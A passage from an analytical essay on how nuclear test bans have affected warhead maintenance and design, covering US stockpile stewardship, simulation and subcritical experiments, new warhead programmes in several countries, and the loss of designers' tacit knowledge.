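The 1996 treaty was only one reason the funding continued. The United States wanted to keep its arsenal and was still not testing it, so it needed the substitutes with or without the treaty. The House of Representatives tried to cut $600 million from stewardship for the 2000 budget year, and after the Senate rejected the treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine expected political support for the programme to weaken. Instead, spending on weapons rose well above its Cold War level. The deal with the laboratories probably mattered most in the mid-1990s, when their budgets were falling and their future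 was in doubt.

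## How do laboratories assess weapons without exploding them?

American weapons laboratories assess old warheads by taking samples apart, simulating the faults they find, and checking the simulations against small experiments and the records of past nuclear tests. This approach is called stockpile stewardship, and expert reviews in 2002 and 2012 found that it could keep existing weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. The US government still officially held this view in July 2026. Stewardship is most trustworthy for weapons that closely resemble ones the laboratories exploded before testing stopped in 1992, because no experiment since then has checked a simulation of a whole weapon.

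### From inspection to repair

Every year, crews pull some warheads of each type from the stockpile, X-ray some of them and take others apart. The United States began these inspections in 1958, mainly to find manufacturing defects, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the American national academies. Planners chose how many weapons to inspect so that inspectors would probably find any given defect within two years.

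Inspecting 11 weapons of each type a year, the figure Garwin gives, will probably find common defects but can easily miss rare ones. Over two years, inspectors see 22 weapons of each type. If a defect affects one weapon in ten, a random sample of 22 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one defective weapon (1 − 0.9²²). If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only about 20 per cent.

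When inspectors find a change, engineers have to determine what kind it is. A part may have aged, or the factory may have departed from the design when it made the weapon. Sometimes the weapon has not changed, but scientists have revised their estimate of how well the design works. Engineers also change weapons deliberately, and then have to show that the change did no harm.

Physicists then simulate the weapon with and without the change, and compare the results with experiments and old test records. If the change makes no important difference, the weapon can stay as it is. Otherwise, the laboratory can replace the part, shorten the time between routine replacements, certify the weapon for lower performance or recommend withdrawing it. Every few decades, a weapon type also goes through a life-extension programme, in which engineers can replace all its aged parts.

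Plutonium ageing is a good example. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and nobody has a century-old sample to examine. Los Alamos and Livermore studied the problem in the laboratory, and in 2007 the JASON scientists used that work to estimate that a weapon's plutonium core, or pit, would last at least 85 to 100 years. A pit made in 1980 would reach 85 years in 2065. The laboratories have continued to study ageing, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) reported that recent plutonium experiments had informed its latest assessment.

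Repairing a weapon can be harder than diagnosing it. The W76, a submarine missile warhead, contains a material code-named Fogbank, which factories had stopped making by the mid-1990s. When engineers set out to extend the warhead's life, the factory had to do a lot of work to make Fogbank to the required standard again, and it did not requalify the process until 2008. The National Research Council blamed a loss of institutional memory, which supercomputers could not have replaced.

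Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's weapons every year. The laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces then report on the state of the stockpile and on whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Livermore's thirtieth annual assessment, finished in the 2025 budget year, covered one type of bomb and two types of warhead (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

### Why a small crack needs a big computer

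A weapons simulation divides the device into a grid of points and calculates, in very short time steps, how the material at each point moves and heats up. Garwin uses an example to show why a flaw makes this much harder. In a perfect sphere, conditions depend only on the distance from the centre, so a detailed calculation might need 1,000 points along one line. An object shaped like an American football is symmetrical only around its long axis, so it needs 1,000 points in each of two directions, or a million in total.

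A crack or a patch of corrosion on one side destroys that symmetry. The calculation then needs 1,000 points in each of three directions, or a billion in total. That is a thousand times as many as the symmetric calculation needs, even though the weapon is the same size and the grid is no finer.

A finer grid further increases the computing required. Halving the distance between points in three dimensions takes eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the simulation takes 16 times as much computing. In general, a grid k times finer takes about k⁴ times as much.

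Designers had worked mostly with symmetrical shapes, but weapons do not age symmetrically, so the United States needed far more powerful computers to look after its weapons than it had needed to design them. The first goal of the computing programme that began in the mid-1990s was detailed three-dimensional simulation.

The table shows some of the machines the laboratories have used since then. The speeds come from the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard benchmark.

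| Date of measurement | Machine | Laboratory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | Sandia | 1.07 trillion |
| November 2000 | ASCI White | Livermore | 4.9 trillion |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 1,030 trillion |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | Livermore | 16,300 trillion |
| November 2018 | Sierra | Livermore | 94,600 trillion |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | Livermore | 1,742,000 trillion |

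El Capitan is about 1.6 million times as fast as ASCI Red, so the top supercomputer speed doubled roughly every 16 months. But making a three-dimensional grid k times finer takes k⁴ times as much computation, so El Capitan can run a grid only about 36 times finer than ASCI Red could in the same time.

Livermore moved El Capitan to classified work in September 2025. In one day, it can run 3,000 three-dimensional weapons problems at standard resolution or 170 at high resolution. A high-resolution run therefore takes about 18 times as much computing, close to the increase expected from halving the grid spacing. Running thousands of standard-resolution simulations is also valuable, because designers can vary each uncertain input and see which ones change the result.

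The laboratories have started using AI models to set up some of this work. A team from all three laboratories built a tool around a specially trained language model to help design targets for fusion experiments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes a demonstration in which a designer gave the tool a hand-drawn sketch and a request in ordinary language. The tool then wrote the input files, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new target design.

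Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the agency would combine El Capitan's computing power with AI to speed up weapons design. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains in *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* that Livermore is adopting AI quickly and with little public oversight. These AI tools let designers explore more possibilities, but they add no new measurements, so an error in the underlying physics code would affect every design produced with them.

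### What the experiments can and cannot show

Hydrodynamic tests use the mock-ups closest in shape and size to a real weapon. In place of plutonium, each mock-up contains another metal, which is solid but flows like a liquid under the pressure of the explosives. At the DARHT facility in Los Alamos, two machines at right angles X-ray the mock-up as it collapses, almost up to the moment when a real weapon would explode. Scientists then compare the position of each part with the computer's prediction.

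The laboratory first used its two X-ray machines together in December 2009. The second machine helps because flawed weapons can be lopsided, which is also why they need bigger simulations. Garwin points out that one picture from any angle is enough to check a sphere, but a lopsided object takes many views, as in a medical scan. Livermore has its own site for such tests, where it carried out its 200th explosive experiment in the 2025 budget year. The main weakness of hydrodynamic tests is that the substitute metal doesn't behave exactly like plutonium.

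Subcritical experiments avoid this problem because they use real plutonium. American scientists carry them out nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, in a laboratory expanded from an old test shaft. In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), the physicist Chris Frankle calls these experiments the laboratories' "only source of ground truth" on plutonium compressed by explosives. Crews had to seal the chamber after each early experiment, but they now put each experiment inside a steel vessel and reuse the room.

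The United States carried out its first two subcritical experiments in 1997. The 27th, Pollux, took place in December 2012, and its new instruments collected more data than all the earlier experiments combined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Experiments were much less frequent over the next 11 years. NNSA (2024) counted 34 up to May 2024, when it began a new series called Nimble with the first experiment since late 2021. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) mentions another, Nob Hill, which brings the total to at least 35. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a series of five more, starting in early 2026.

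The main instrument in these experiments is Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines that scientists have used since 2003. Two new machines are on the way. ZEUS will fire neutrons into the plutonium as it collapses and measure how close it comes to a self-sustaining reaction. Scorpius, an accelerator about 400 feet long, will X-ray the last part of the collapse several times in rapid succession, including in full weapon assemblies.

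Scorpius is also evidence that the laboratories' knowledge is still incomplete. In 2014, more than two decades after the last American test, they decided that they needed to know more about how plutonium behaves late in the collapse. The Nevada site's operator, NNSS, once expected the machine by 2025. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the most recent completion date as 2033 and puts the cost of the new machines and their tunnels at about $3.3 billion.

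Neither kind of experiment can reproduce the fusion stage of a weapon. For that, the laboratories use the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which aims 192 laser beams at a target holding a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. In its best shot, in April 2025, the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules of energy to the target, and the fuel released 8.6. Physicists can use these shots to study matter at temperatures and pressures otherwise found only in a nuclear explosion or a star.

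The laser has also replaced part of the weapon-effects testing once done in tunnels. In October 2025, scientists placed small samples of old and new weapons plutonium next to a fusion shot to see how a warhead might withstand the radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion.

The record shot released about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, and even a one-kiloton explosion releases nearly half a million times as much. A fusion capsule also differs from a weapon in more than size, so a good shot can test a code's physics but cannot test a warhead. Livermore has temporarily reduced the laser's maximum energy while it repairs worn optics, and it plans an upgrade that could raise fusion yields above 30 megajoules.

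### Why old explosions still matter

Each experiment covers only part of what happens in a weapon, so scientists rely on the codes to join the parts together. Checking the whole calculation requires data from a nuclear explosion, and the United States has records of more than a thousand. The most useful records come from the last 15 years or so of testing, because the instruments were better and many of the devices were closely related to weapons still in service.

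In the testing era, designers did not understand all the physics, so their codes contained numbers they adjusted until the calculation matched the test. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, told Gibson that nuclear testing was "the world's biggest shortcut", because designers could explode a weapon to see whether it worked without understanding every detail.

Adjusting a code in this way can hide its errors. Suppose a code overestimates one effect and underestimates another, and the two errors cancel. It will give the right yield for the weapon that designers tuned it to, and probably for similar weapons, so the original match won't reveal either error. In a different design, one effect may be much stronger than the other, so the errors no longer cancel and the prediction is wrong.

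Modern codes have fewer of these adjustable numbers and rely more on measured properties of materials. Checking the codes against records of old explosions is useful but not conclusive, because the physicists already know the results. The parts of a weapon may also interact in ways that no experiment on a single part would reveal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) therefore recommends experiments that combine many parts under conditions as close as possible to the real ones, which reduces how far the codes must extrapolate.

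The fusion laser showed how far wrong a simulation can be when there is no earlier success to compare it with. When the National Research Council published its report in 2012, Livermore was aiming to achieve ignition within two years, which meant getting more energy out of the fuel than the laser delivered. Its simulations had indicated that the laser was powerful enough. Livermore did not achieve ignition until December 2022, after a decade of experiments had exposed problems that the simulations had missed or underestimated.

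This is strong evidence that excellent computers and scientists can't make up for missing data, but it doesn't mean the codes are wrong about existing warheads, which, unlike the capsules, had worked in full-scale tests. If a weapon is nearly identical to one the laboratories exploded, the simulation only has to predict the effect of a small change. For a very different design, it has to predict everything, and old tests help much less.

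### Comparing margins with uncertainties

A simulation is never exactly right, so the laboratories need a way to decide whether it is good enough. Since the early 2000s they have compared a margin, M, with an uncertainty, U. The margin is the gap between the best estimate of a weapon's performance and the minimum required. The uncertainty is how far off those two numbers could be. Confidence is high when M/U is well above 1, but the weapon might fail if the ratio is close to 1 or lower.

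Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first stage of a weapon must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the second, and the best estimate is that it will release 130. The margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is a comfortable 3. If ageing lowers the best estimate to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 16, the margin falls to 20 and the ratio to 1.25.

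The laboratory could replace the aged part, which would restore the margin. It could also run experiments, far smaller than a nuclear test, to learn more about the ageing. If these reduced the uncertainty to 8, the ratio would rise to 2.5, giving the laboratory more confidence in the warhead without any change to the weapon itself.

According to the National Research Council, some current weapons have relatively high ratios and others relatively low ones. The method's weakness is that U must also be estimated. It can allow for errors that scientists know they might be making, but not for an effect that nobody has thought of. A wide margin protects against some such effects, which is why both academy reviews put so much weight on margins.

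### Are the old weapons still reliable?

The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under a complete test ban if it spent enough on the right things. The review recommended more inspections and wider margins, and warned against unnecessary changes to the nuclear parts. Garwin had also warned against such changes, because engineers would have to rely on computation to prove that a new part was as good as the old one.

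Ten years later, the National Research Council found that the laboratories were better at maintaining weapons without tests than the 2002 review had predicted. They had solved every technical problem so far, and the directors had stated in every annual letter that no nuclear test was necessary. The committee was confident enough to consider some changes that the earlier review had discouraged, such as reusing nuclear parts from other tested weapons.

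But it was also "gravely concerned" about inspections, which for several years had produced too little data for designers to judge ageing. The directors warned that confidence would decline unless this improved. Stewardship can fail simply because too few weapons are inspected, and faster computers or bigger lasers would not fix that.

The official assessment had not changed by July 2026. GAO reported that the United States still refrains from testing because its agencies judge that they don't need tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget request had no separate line for nuclear tests. The agencies that made this judgment also run the stewardship programme, so they have an interest in the programme's success. However, they have maintained the judgment under a president who has threatened to resume testing, which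 makes it more credible.

Sceptics believe confidence must eventually run out. Their first argument is that small changes build up in a weapon until it no longer matches the one designers tested. The National Research Council replied that ageing is the only physical change that builds up from year to year, and that engineers can reverse it by replacing parts. This reply is persuasive as long as factories can make new parts to the old standard, but the trouble with Fogbank showed that this is not guaranteed.

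The sceptics also cite the record of past faults. In the 1980s the analyst J. W. Rosengren listed faults in weapons already in service as evidence that the United States had to keep testing. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, answered that almost none of them supported that conclusion, because either engineers could have fixed the fault without a nuclear test or the weapon had entered service without enough tests. The National Academy of Sciences sided with Kidder and added that the failures had all appeared within three years of a weapon entering service. The weapons in the current stockpile passed that age long ago.

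If the United States returned to explosive testing, it would need hundreds of tests to prove that its stockpile was reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the weapons of one type work, it would have to test 59 of them without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The stockpile had seven main types in 2012, so testing every type to this standard would have taken more than 400 explosions.

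This calculation is about faults that vary from one weapon to the next. The sceptics' best argument is that a single explosion could reveal an error that affects every weapon of a type, such as a bad replacement part that the laboratories approved because of a mistake in their codes. In *On The Future of Nuclear Testing in America*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes testing, Spaulding (2023) argues that scientists now understand weapons far better than they did when they could explode them. He is probably right, and this makes such an error less likely, but it can't rule one out.

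The case for stewardship is strong for existing weapons that the laboratories have changed very little, because the old tests still apply to them almost directly. Each substantial change weakens that case. The National Research Council accepted that the United States might one day need a test to confirm a serious fault or prove that a repair had worked. At the time of its report, the government had to be able to conduct such a test within two to three years of a presidential order.

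## How far has warhead design advanced since testing stopped?

As far as the public record shows, none of the five older nuclear powers has deployed a radically new kind of nuclear weapon since it stopped testing. The United States has refurbished and modified old warheads, and France has deployed two newer ones that it certified with simulations and laboratory experiments. The next new American warhead is due to enter production in the mid-2030s, with nuclear parts based on designs the United States exploded before testing ended. This is roughly what we would expect if the ban kept designers close to what they already knew. But governments also wanted fewer new weapons after the Cold War, and warhead design had slowed well before 1992.

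### From refurbished weapons to new types

A test ban matters more the further a weapon departs from one that has exploded successfully. In a refurbishment, engineers replace worn parts of a tested weapon with parts of "nearly identical form, fit, and function", as the National Research Council puts it. In a modification, they keep tested nuclear parts but change what the weapon can do, for example by adding a guidance system or lowering the yield. A close new design has nuclear parts that are based on tested ones but may differ in some respects. A new type works on a different principle, like the X-ray laser of the 1980s, in which a nuclear explosion would have powered a beam weapon.

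Official labels are a poor guide to these differences. The Department of Energy (2024) uses "warhead acquisition" for a weapon that meets a need no existing warhead can meet, but requires it to be based on tested designs and to need no explosive test. So a "new" American warhead is, by definition, closely related to an old one. "Modification" can also cover a lot of change. According to GAO's *Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024), the B61 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1968, has had 13 designated versions, from the B61-0 to the B61-12.

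The table sorts the main programmes by what is publicly known about their nuclear parts.

| Weapon | Kind of change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| W76-1 submarine warhead (US) | Refurbishment | In service |
| W88 Alteration 370 (US) | Refurbishment | Production finished in December 2025 |
| W80-4 cruise missile warhead (US) | Refurbishment, for a new missile | First complete warhead due in 2027 |
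| W76-2 low-yield warhead (US) | Modification | Delivered in the 2020 budget year |
| B61-12 guided bomb (US) | Modification | Production finished |
| B61-13 higher-yield bomb (US) | Modification | First bomb finished in May 2025 |
| W87-1 land-based missile warhead (US) | Officially a modification, with newly made plutonium cores | Production due in the early 2030s |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead (US) | Close new design | Cancelled |
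| W93 submarine warhead (US) | Close new design | In development, with production due in the mid-2030s |
| TNA air-launched warhead (France) | Close new design | In service |
| TNO submarine warhead (France) | Close new design | In service |
| Replacement submarine warhead (Britain) | Probably a close new design | In development |
| X-ray laser (US) | New type | Abandoned |

### Old nuclear parts in better weapons

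Much of the American work since 1992 has been refurbishment. For the W76, factories made new parts for the first stage to the original specifications. Refurbishment can also involve changes to the design, as in a programme for the W87 missile warhead, where engineers modified the nuclear package to make the weapon more reliable. The National Research Council describes that programme as successful.

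Modifications have given the armed forces new options. The B61-12 was the first bomb in its family with precision guidance, according to *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades* (Trevithick, 2026). The higher-yield B61-13 is based directly on the B61-12, and Williams told Congress that the new bomb gives the president more options against hardened and large-area targets. By September 2026, a factory in Tennessee had made all the sealed nuclear subassemblies the B61-13 programme needed, seven months early (NNSA, 2026). The Navy also received a small number of low-yield W76-2 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

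These weapons improved mainly in ways that could be checked without a nuclear explosion. Engineers can drop a guided bomb with no nuclear charge as often as they like, and they can fly a missile with a dummy warhead to test a new reentry body, the shell that protects a warhead as it reenters the atmosphere. In August 2026 the United States completed the first unit of a new reentry body model for the W76, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit*.

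The National Academy of Sciences had foreseen this in 2002, when it wrote that tested nuclear parts could go into modified or even entirely new delivery systems. Greater accuracy made the weapons more useful while their nuclear parts changed little. This is a form of displacement, as effort moved from the part designers could no longer test to the parts they still could.

### American attempts at a new warhead

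The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious American attempt at a new warhead after testing ended. Congress began funding it in the 2005 budget year. It was meant to replace ageing warheads, without nuclear testing, with ones that had wider safety margins and were easier to manufacture. The government chose a design from Livermore in 2007, but Congress then withheld the money, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009.

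The cancellation is weak evidence about whether the warhead would have worked. The National Research Council lists it with several other projects that failed for a mix of reasons, including technical and political objections, a lack of policy guidance, and a shortage of money. The Obama administration's 2010 policy allowed new nuclear parts based on tested designs, but only when refurbishment or parts from another tested warhead could not meet a critical goal.

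The W87-1 has also had a slow start. The weapons agency made key design decisions from 2010, stopped work in 2014 and started again in the 2019 budget year, according to another GAO report. The warhead will replace the W78, which dates from 1979. Its estimated cost is $15.9 billion (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

The Trump administration announced the W93 in February 2020. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) reported that the decision reversed Obama's policy against developing new nuclear weapons, but that the W93 would borrow its nuclear package from an existing weapon. Charles Verdon, then in charge of weapons programmes at the NNSA, described the design slightly differently, as based on a device that the United States had exploded underground in Nevada, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 07*. The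 Department of Energy (2023) says that all the key nuclear components will follow designs that are already deployed, previously tested, or both, which is consistent with either account.

The difference matters because a package taken unchanged from a weapon in service would make the W93 a modification, while one adapted from an old experimental device could contain more untested features. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the head of US nuclear forces refused in 2020 to tell Congress whether the W93 was a new weapon.

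In September 2026 the Navy announced that the W93 programme had begun engineering and manufacturing development, in which engineers complete the production design and show that factories can make the warhead (Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development*, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* reports an official cost estimate of $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion.

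The United States' decision to rely on tested nuclear designs is among the best evidence that the ban still restrains designers. It has the records of more than a thousand tests, the fastest weapons computers and plenty of money, but it is still unwilling to build a warhead that departs far from those it has tested. Part of the reason may be political, since Congress would be wary of paying for a warhead that might later need a test. But Congress would have little reason to worry about that if everyone believed that simulation could fully replace testing.

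Some critics think even the planned changes to tested designs go too far. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *The W93 Warhead and Other Future New-Design Nuclear Weapons* (2022) warns that newly made plutonium cores will probably differ considerably from tested ones, which could weaken confidence in the weapons or push the United States back to testing. The group opposes the production programme, and official statements about tested designs contradict its prediction of large changes, but nobody outside the government can check those statements.

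### France and Britain

France has gone furthest in putting newer warheads into service without testing them as finished weapons. Mian reports that the French nuclear weapons complex says the air-launched TNA was the first warhead in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated by simulation and laboratory testing. The TNO, for submarine missiles, followed in 2016 and is reportedly more reliable and longer-lasting than the warhead it replaced.

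The TNA and TNO warheads are a smaller advance than they sound, because both draw on a deliberately robust nuclear design that France tested in its final series of 1995–96 to prepare for the coming test ban. They show that a country can use simulation to turn a tested concept into a deployed warhead, which is a real achievement, but they don't show that simulation can produce a trustworthy warhead from an untested concept.

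Britain announced its replacement warhead in February 2020. An official review in 2013 had estimated that a new ballistic missile warhead would take 17 years, even if designers began with "a relatively well-understood concept" and had American help with the non-nuclear parts. A cruise missile warhead less closely based on the existing one would take about 24 years and carry more risk. Both plans relied on computer models and hydrodynamic tests. If the 17-year estimate is right, a programme that began in 2020 will deliver its first certified warhead in about 2037.

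The American and British programmes are also linked. Los Alamos National Laboratory says both countries will use the W93's Mk7 reentry body, and Exchange Monitor reported that senior Pentagon officials said the W93 could contribute technology to the British warhead. Britain's progress will therefore be weak evidence of what a country could do with only its own test data.

### Russia and China

Rady Ilkaev, the scientific director of one of Russia's two warhead design laboratories, wrote that the laboratory's current work includes creating "new types of nuclear warheads" for new military capabilities and using advances in computing and microelectronics to make warheads more effective. Mian treats this as a sign that Russia doesn't expect the treaty to hold it back.

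But Ilkaev was describing an aim, and his laboratory benefits when the government believes the lab can achieve it. "New type" can also mean a warhead of familiar design for a new missile. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that Russia was developing several "exotic" weapons. The best known of these, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, are new ways of carrying a warhead, so they don't show whether the warhead itself is new.

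China's arsenal has recently grown mainly in the number of warheads. Williams cited a Pentagon projection that China could have more than a thousand by 2030. Such growth requires factories and plutonium or uranium, but China could use designs it tested before 1996. The American accusations of secret testing make the record harder to interpret because, if they are true, small nuclear explosions might have contributed to any new Chinese warhead. Neither country's public record is detailed enough to show how far its newer warheads depart from tested ones.

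### Garwin's forecast and Mian's

In 1997 Garwin expected countries to be able to maintain their weapons for decades without tests, but not to develop radically new types such as the X-ray laser. He thought they might build new thermonuclear weapons similar to familiar ones, but would not fully trust them. Because countries would care most about reliability, he expected them to do little beyond maintaining and remaking their existing weapons.

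Almost 20 years later, Mian argued that the treaty might not significantly constrain any country's weapons development. Besides the French, British and Russian plans, he pointed to a 2015 American law that committed the government to maintaining every skill needed to design, certify and build nuclear weapons. He also cited Pakistan, which has announced new kinds of weapons after only a few tests.

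Garwin was right about maintenance, at least for the first three decades. He also seems to have been right about radical designs, since no country is known to have deployed one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missile defence programme that paid for the X-ray laser shrank as the Cold War ended, so the laser might have been abandoned even if testing had continued.

Garwin's expectation that countries would mostly stick to maintenance now looks too strong. France replaced its warheads with newer designs, and the United States is adding the W93 to its arsenal to rely less on the W76. Garwin thought it "most unlikely" that the United States would try to substitute new designs for reliable old ones. The W93 is not quite such a substitution, because it will use tested nuclear designs, but it goes far beyond maintaining old weapons.

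Mian was right that governments would keep paying for new warheads and would deploy at least some of them. France deployed the TNO as he expected, Britain has committed to a new warhead, and American plans are more ambitious than they were in 2016. But none of the warheads whose origins are known differs greatly from a tested design. Mian wrote that countries could build new warheads "with varying degrees of confidence", which is close to Garwin's position.

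Much of the disagreement between Garwin and Mian comes from their asking different questions. Garwin asked how far a designer could depart from tested weapons and still trust the result. Mian asked whether the treaty would bring the world closer to disarmament, which a steady supply of slightly different warheads hinders nearly as much as a supply of entirely new ones. On the narrower question of design, Garwin's forecast has held up better.

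Both supporters and opponents of the treaty accept his main point. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) supports the treaty because it limits improvements in the quality of nuclear weapons. Spring (2012), in *CTBT*, opposes it partly for that reason, arguing that the armed forces may one day need an entirely new weapon. The National Academy of Sciences also accepted in 2002 that the United States could not certify new designs with as much confidence as it had in its existing weapons.

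Comparing the weapons designers wanted with those developed since may show what the ban has blocked. In 2014 John Foster, a former director of Livermore, reportedly called for prototypes of three weapons: a very low-yield weapon for precise delivery, one that would destroy communications with an electromagnetic pulse, and one that would penetrate the ground to reach buried targets. The W76-2 comes closest to the first, and a new bomb for buried targets is in development. No electromagnetic pulse weapon appears among the announced American programmes. Such a weapon might be harder to base on existing warheads because it would need an unusual pattern of energy output, but a lack of military interest could explain its absence equally well.

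### A test of the two views in the next few years

American plans announced in 2026 may give clearer evidence. According to Liang, the proposed 2027 budget suggests three novel weapons. One is air-delivered and probably a bunker-buster, and the other two may correspond to studies of a new reentry system and a future submarine warhead. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed $77 million for the B94 bomb, which Trevithick thinks is probably the bunker-buster.

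Williams has promised to demonstrate novel systems within two years and, within another two, to deliver weapons the armed forces can field. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), he says the laboratories' AI tools will help them produce weapons tailored to particular threats. His main example is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Scientists designed it with a commercial AI model and built it partly by 3D printing. Engineers can test Aires Tide by flying it, and it is not a warhead, so it is weak evidence that AI can speed up the design of parts they cannot test.

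A four-year schedule is plausible if "novel" means a tested nuclear package in a new casing. Four years would be remarkably fast for a new nuclear design, given that the W93 will take about 15. It would be strong evidence for Mian's view if the laboratories certified a nuclear package very different from anything they had exploded and military commanders accepted it. Another weapon built around old nuclear parts would fit Garwin's view.

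### Had warhead design already levelled off?

According to the National Academy of Sciences, American warhead design advanced fastest in the first 20 years of testing, from 1945 to about 1965, when designers achieved higher yields, higher yields for a given weight, and other features of military value. In the 1960s and 1970s they explored weapons with special effects, such as less residual radiation or more neutrons. None won lasting support from the armed forces, and none was in the stockpile in 2002. The designs that remained in the stockpile date mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s, when progress had levelled off.

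The United States kept testing throughout that plateau, about 15 times a year between 1976 and 1990. These tests did not restore the earlier pace of improvement, so the ban cannot be the main reason that yield for a given weight has stopped improving. But the plateau applied to the kinds of warhead the military was asking for. In the 1980s, designers were still using test explosions to explore new types, such as the X-ray laser, and the ban put an end to that. Most such ideas would probably have failed, as most earlier ones did, but no one can say what the rest would have produced.

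Demand for new warheads also fell before testing stopped. Spring says the United States developed about 100 types of nuclear warhead, or roughly two for every year of testing. The last new one, the W88, joined the stockpile in 1988, four years before the last test. In September 1991, with the Soviet Union collapsing, the government cancelled the B90, a bomb for use against submarines and targets on land, even though it could still legally test.

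For most of the next three decades, American governments had little interest in new warheads. President George W. Bush's administration wanted a bomb that could reach deeply buried bunkers, but the government gave up the project in 2005. President Obama's policy then ruled out new nuclear weapons. Because there was so little demand for new warheads, the lack of new designs in this period is poor evidence of what the test ban prevented.

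The years since 2020 are better evidence of whether the test ban limits warhead design, because the American government wants new warheads again and is willing to pay for them, while testing remains halted. If weak demand had been the only obstacle, designers should now be moving well away from their old designs. So far they have stayed close to them, which suggests that the ban does limit them, though mainly in directions that the armed forces had not been pursuing when testing stopped.

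A compute cap that took effect while larger training runs were still bringing large gains would probably hold back AI more than the 1996 treaty held back warhead design, because the treaty came after the gains from nuclear testing had slowed.

It is harder to say whether the ban has slowed the development of an individual warhead. The W93 is expected to take about 15 years from announcement to production, but much of the delay in current programmes has nothing to do with nuclear testing. When development of the W80-4 began, only 5 of the 42 technologies officials were tracking had reached the required level of readiness. The figure for the B61-12 was 12 of 37. Both weapons reuse a tested design, and engineers can test most of a weapon's parts without a nuclear explosion.

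A shortage of plutonium cores has probably been a greater obstacle to some new weapons than the test ban. The United States has made very few cores since 1989. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that if the country wanted more weapons of previously tested designs, its main problem would be making the cores rather than being unable to test.

### Can designers pass on what they know?

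Warhead design may also decline because people forget how to do it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in 1995 in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, which Mian cites. They drew on the history of several countries' bomb programmes and on interviews with designers. They argued that some of what a designer knows is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. Users can't learn from a computer code which of its approximations to distrust, or whether a small difference from a tested weapon is harmless. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, the documents they left might not be enough. Nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to work out much of the craft again.

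The Soviet Union's first bomb gives this argument some support. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on documents that fully described the American plutonium bomb, yet Soviet scientists did not explode a copy until August 1949. But they also had to produce the plutonium, which takes years even with a complete design. If a country lost its craft knowledge today, it could start again with far better computers and physics than anyone had in 1945. Uninvention is therefore much less likely for a simple bomb than for a compact thermonuclear warhead.

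The United States has clearly lost knowledge of how to make warhead materials and parts. The best-known case is Fogbank, a material for the W76 that the factory had to relearn how to produce. Plutonium cores are a larger case. In October 2024, Los Alamos finished the first new core for the W87-1 that met the standard for use in a weapon. Hoagland, a senior official in the weapons programme, told senators that this restored a dormant capability. The agency asked for $4.9 billion for such work in 2027.

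These losses happened because the government stopped ordering the parts, not because of the test ban, which has never prohibited the manufacture of nuclear weapons. The National Academy of Sciences similarly judged that the lack of new weapons to develop did more than the lack of testing to make good designers hard to recruit and keep. A laboratory could therefore lose its expertise without a ban if demand for its products ended, while continued demand might preserve much of that expertise under a ban.

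Congress has tried to preserve warhead designers' skills by giving them practice. The 2015 law that Mian cites set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, whose staff are to work through the whole cycle of design, prototypes, flight tests and certification plans, and pass on "direct experience" to the next generation. Mian compared this kind of work to shadow-boxing, and noted in 2016 that the programme apparently had no money. The effort has since grown. In 2025 the agency formed a team to develop weapons faster, and for 2027 it requested $499 million for rapid development, up from $305 million for the offices that previously did this work.

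The W87-1 and W93 are probably better training than any exercise, because designers have to produce something that the armed forces will accept and factories can make. But they come late. A designer who was 30 at the last American test in 1992 is now 64, so few of the people who learned from full-scale tests will still be working when the W93 enters production. Their successors can check calculations against old test records and small experiments, but they will have to certify the W93 without having seen one of their own designs explode.

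## Did the bans hold back newcomers more than established nuclear states?

The bans held newcomers back more, but mainly in advanced weapons. A country can build a simple nuclear weapon without testing it, and South Africa built six that way. A compact thermonuclear weapon is much harder to trust without testing, so the countries that had mastered one before testing stopped kept an advantage that others can't match without test explosions of their own.

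### Unequal records

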